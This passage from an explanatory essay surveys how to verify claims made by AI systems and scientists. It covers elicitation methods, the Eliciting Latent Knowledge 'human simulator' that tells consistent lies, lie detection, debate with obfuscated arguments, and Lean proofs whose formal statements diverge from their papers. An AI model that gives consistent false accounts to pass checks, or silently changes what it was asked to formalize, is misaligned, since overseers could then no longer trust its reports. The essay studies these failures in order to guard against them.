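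Wen and colleagues tested the method on common misconceptions, solutions to school mathematics problems, and judgments of which of two replies was more helpful. Models trained on its labels did about as well as models trained on the best available labels, and better than models trained on crowd workers' labels. The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outperformed a counterpart trained with human supervision.

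The method can bring out a concept that the model already has, but the developer cannot choose which one. When researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by a team including Callum Canavan and Fabien Roger, later tested how much the search itself contributes. Showing a model examples with random labels produced more than half of the improvement that examples with correct labels produced. Repeatedly feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, produced most of the rest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

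*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) introduced harder tests. Some data sets had a feature more prominent than truth, some had far more examples of one label than the other, and some included questions without a clear answer. None of the methods tested performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Questions that people cannot judge may well have all three problems, and nobody could use correct answers to check whether they do.

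### Can a false account be just as consistent?

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the most serious version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's predictions take the theft into account, but a person who watches the video sees nothing wrong.

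The owner wants to train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, but can only train it on examples where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these examples. One is a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, and the other is a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. After the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

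Asking more questions may not expose the human simulator. It can answer that the diamond is in place, that the camera works and that nobody entered the room. These answers are all false, but they are consistent with each other because they come from one coherent picture of the vault, just as statistics calculated from invented records can agree.

Real people contradict themselves, so an exact imitation of one would fail some consistency checks. But training could remove those contradictions by making the imagined person more careful, without making the reporter more honest.

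One reply is that a false account may be harder to maintain than a true one. The human simulator has to predict what a person would believe about every new detail, while the direct translator can use knowledge the AI already has, so a training method that favored simple or fast reporters might favor the honest one. Christiano and colleagues considered this and were not convinced, because a person's picture of the vault may be much simpler than the AI's. Predicting the person's beliefs could then take less work than translating the AI's knowledge into human terms.

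There is some evidence that false accounts are hard to maintain. When Carlisle examined trial spreadsheets, he found false data in some trials whose summary tables had looked normal. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues asked language models a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A simple classifier could usually detect from the answers whether the model had lied, even for models and kinds of lie not seen in training. In the sucrose example, the model had written the right answer a few lines before it answered 0.

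Other evidence favors Christiano and colleagues' view. The probe that tracked Alice's opinion is a small example of a consistency condition selecting what somebody believes instead of what is true. And much of the evidence against LaCour's survey came from outside the paper.

The evidence for the reply is also weak in one respect, because none of these false accounts was made to pass the test that exposed it. The researchers who reported the trials did not expect anyone to sort their spreadsheets, and nobody had trained the language models to pass the unrelated questions. When consistency is the reward, training removes whatever contradictions the check can find, and a reporter can achieve that by telling the truth or by telling a more consistent false story. A scale under the diamond would distinguish the two, provided the thief had not tampered with it and the human simulator could not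 predict what the owner would read on it.

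## When does a cheap check amount to full verification?

A scale under the diamond would give the owner an anchor, which is a fact the owner can know without relying on the AI. Some checks in mathematics and computing combine an anchor with random questions. These checks take far less work than finding the answer, yet an answer that passes them is almost certainly right.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for checking whether a matrix product is correct. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The bottom-right entry of their product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

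Now suppose someone claims that the product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). A checker can test C without multiplying A by B:

1. Choose a random list r of zeros and ones, one for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two results. If C is the true product, they agree for every r.

For r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), because 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. A times (11, 15) is (41, 93). But C times r is (41, 94), so C is wrong. The table shows all four possible choices of r.

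| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Two of the four choices expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the choices expose any error. To see why, suppose C has a wrong entry in some column, and fix every number in r except the one for that column. In the wrong entry's row, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one choice in each such pair exposes the error.

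A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of passing 20 independent rounds. If 30% of claimed products were wrong, passing all 20 rounds would lower the probability of an error to less than one in a million. In the earlier example, where the check had a sensitivity of 10%, a pass lowered it only to 28%.

Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the usual method takes a trillion steps, counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step. Twenty rounds of the test take about six billion steps, or 0.6% as many.

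### What GRIM lacks

Freivalds' test works because the checker holds A and B. A reader who runs GRIM has only a mean and a group size, both supplied by the author, and not the individual ratings. Likewise, someone who had only C could reject an entry of 50.5, since multiplying and adding whole numbers never gives a fraction, but would have to accept 51.

The checker also has to choose r at random after the claimant has committed to C. If the claimant knew that r would be (1, 1), they could change the second row to (42, 51). Both entries would be wrong but would still add up to 93. Authors likewise know in advance what GRIM will test, so anyone who wants to pass can run it first.

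Finally, every possible error must fail a large share of the possible challenges. GRIM rejects 72% of random two-decimal means for 28 people, a higher rate than one round of Freivalds' test guarantees. But it never rejects the other 28%, and repeating it on the same mean always gives the same result.

Even Freivalds' test verifies only the multiplication. If matrix A contains the wrong patients' blood pressures, a correctly computed product will pass every round and still be useless.

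### Claims too large to recompute

Some computations have too many intermediate steps to read in a reasonable time. *Lecture 20*, a set of notes from an MIT cryptography course, explains that researchers do not believe every long computation has a much shorter written proof. An interactive proof gets around this by having the verifier ask a more powerful prover a series of random questions instead of reading a fixed document.

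The sum-check protocol, a basic example, tests a claimed sum of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones. For g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy, the four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose a dishonest prover claims they add up to 11.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true one is 8x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 9, which add up to 10 and would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends 9x + 1, whose values add up to 11.
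2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 46, when it is really 41.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for g(5, y). The true one is 11y + 15, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The prover sends 16y + 15, whose values add up to 46.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 127. The verifier works out g(5, 7) directly, gets 92 and rejects the claim.

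A false total forces the prover to send a false formula, which is wrong almost everywhere. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier would have missed the first lie only if it had happened to pick x = 0. Katz gives the general rule in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a nonzero polynomial of degree d (one whose highest power is d) is zero at no more than d points. Two different formulas of that degree can therefore agree at no more than d points.

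With 60 variables, there are more than a billion billion values to add up, but the protocol takes only 60 rounds. Suppose no variable appears to a power higher than two, and the verifier picks each random number from about two billion billion possibilities. The verifier then has less than a one in ten quadrillion chance of accepting a false total.

a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* states that the verifier must still be able to evaluate the original formula at one random point. The protocol reduces checking a huge sum to that single calculation.

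Computer scientists have extended the idea from sums to whole programs. The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, divides a computation into layers. It uses sum-check to turn a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and repeats this step until the claim is about the inputs, which the verifier holds. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) covers this work up to modern systems that produce short proofs without revealing the underlying data.

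In principle, a hospital could use such a system to prove that a published mean is exactly what its software calculated from a sealed file of patient records. That would rule out typing errors in the mean, including those that GRIM misses. But the proof would be just as valid if someone had invented the records.

### Debate between AI systems

Most questions people ask an AI are not sums over a formula. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides which one wins.

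For example, suppose one AI claims a company's million invoices add up to $80 million, and the other claims the total is lower. The first has to give subtotals for ten batches of invoices. The second picks a batch with a wrong subtotal, and the first has to divide that batch into ten as well. After six steps, they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

Irving and colleagues used the theory of interactive proofs to show that a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

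In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal. However, the judge could see each pixel directly and rely on it, and few real disputes can be settled by evidence that clear.

#### Flaws that neither side can find

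The invoice debate works only if the honest AI can identify which batch is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that its opponent can tell the conclusion is false but can't find the false step.

Factoring shows how an argument can contain an error that is impractical to find. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing either factor. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of the 1,000 claims about ranges is false, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Here the judge could run the quick test, but most questions have no such shortcut.

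Choosing a claim at random hardly helps. A random challenge exposes a wrong matrix product at least half the time, but here it would find the false claim only once in 1,000 attempts. The debaters would then have to divide that range again, and they would need about 100 rounds to reach a single number.

The judge also can't reject every long argument that the opponent claims has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent could make the same claim about a correct argument.

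Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has trouble showing that any of the probabilities is wrong.

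Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 essential steps doesn't meet this condition. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if the steps are independent and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An honest debater therefore has to find an argument that does meet the condition, and nobody knows how many true claims have one.

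### Machine-checked proof

A computer can catch hidden flaws in a mathematical proof by checking every step. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write proofs as code, and a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. A proof may take years to find, but checking it is fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks Lean's entire main mathematics library, Mathlib, in about 100 seconds.

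A file of Lean code is not enough to show that a theorem is proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to make sure that the code compiles, that the compiler processes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, since an extra axiom could assume the conclusion.

Compiling a proof can itself be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory while compiling the code, which compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

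The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura, who created Lean, published reports on such bugs twice in August 2026 and writes that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, and also proved that whatever this kernel accepts is free of contradictions if standard set theory is. The compiler that builds this kernel could have a bug too, so the Lean team also made a version in another language, Rust. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way, so passing both is better evidence that a proof is correct than passing only one.

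#### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

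A mistake that makes a formal statement false is harmless because nobody can prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such primes.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is a good reason to trust the definitions, but it is not a rigorous check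 of them.

A Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the formula x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof, which factored the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). (Setting x to 0 exposes the mistake, because the original formula gives 1 and the wrong factors give −1.)

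Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Another step uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. The Lean code still proves the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician reusing one of its intermediate results can't assume Lean has checked it.

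They also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out checking the translation of an ordinary paper.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts described progress on 372 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company has also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

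According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence that the code prevented errors. If Lean made no difference, the chance that three random manuscripts would all lack code is 0.55³, or about 17%. Since a single error caused all three withdrawals, they are better treated as one case, which gives a chance of 55%. The better reason to trust the manuscripts with Lean code is that a proof with an invalid step does not compile.

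That reason applies only to what the code states. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result. When the Xena post appeared in November, nobody had systematically compared the statements or compiled all the code, though the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

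For the manuscripts without code, readers have to rely on mathematicians and on language models that can read proofs, both of which miss errors.

### What could anchor an empirical claim?

A proof checker cannot establish whether 20 patients took a painkiller. Verifying an empirical claim requires evidence from the world, and each of the main possible sources of that evidence covers only part of the claim.

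#### Raw instrument records

Carlisle found many more problems in trials when he had individual participant data, but authors can invent a spreadsheet just as they can invent a table. A file that an instrument writes automatically is harder to fake. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, gives the example of X-ray diffraction, which reveals a crystal's structure. The processed result is often two columns of numbers, which anyone can fabricate in minutes with AI.

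The raw file from a large research facility also records the beam's energy, the detector's calibration, the geometry of the instrument and the time of each measurement. These values have to fit one another and the state of the machine on that date, which is seldom public in enough detail for a forger to copy. The facility may also have its own records, which would give a checker evidence independent of the authors.

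Reeves-McLaren argues, rather than shows by experiment, that such files are hard to forge, and the argument may weaken as AI improves. Even an authentic file does not show which sample was in the machine. A scientist could load the wrong one, just as a biologist can unknowingly study the wrong cells.

The analysis can also go wrong afterward. Reeves-McLaren describes a study in which 61 laboratories calculated the surface areas of porous materials from the same 18 sets of measurements. For one material, the highest answer was more than five times the lowest.

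#### A plan registered in advance

Before they collect data, researchers can also publish a dated plan of what they will measure, how many people they will study and how they will analyze the results. Like the person who claims a matrix product, they have to commit before they know how the test will turn out.

A registered plan can reveal omissions that arithmetic cannot. If a registered plan for the study of bitter drinks had listed both sets of ratings, any reader could have noticed that one was missing from the article.

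A registered study plan contains no data, so it can't show that the data are real. Researchers can register a badly designed study, or collect the data before registering and pretend they haven't. In Bramley and colleagues' study, researchers had registered the fatally flawed trials about as often as the others. Registration is also useful only if someone compares the plan with the finished paper.

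#### An independent replication

The most direct test is for another team to repeat the study with its own materials and instruments. The journal *Organic Syntheses* requires this before it publishes a chemical procedure. According to Reeves-McLaren, the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because their results could not be reproduced. Such checks are rare elsewhere. For 89% of metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, no independent team had made the material again within five to 11 years of publication.

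A successful replication is strong evidence that the result is repeatable, but the explanation may still be wrong. A second survey of coffee drinkers would show the same link with lung cancer if it also left out smoking. A failed replication does not show which team made a mistake, or whether either did, because the original result could be right for its own participants or conditions but not for the new ones.

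Replication is also expensive, so a funder or journal can repeat only a small share of studies. Choosing them at random after publication would at least keep authors from knowing which results will be tested. But replicating one experiment usually won't reveal an error in another. If a laboratory has invented one of its 100 results, replicating ten at random has only a 10% chance of including it. By contrast, one round of Freivalds' test has at least a 50% chance of exposing a single wrong entry among 100 million.
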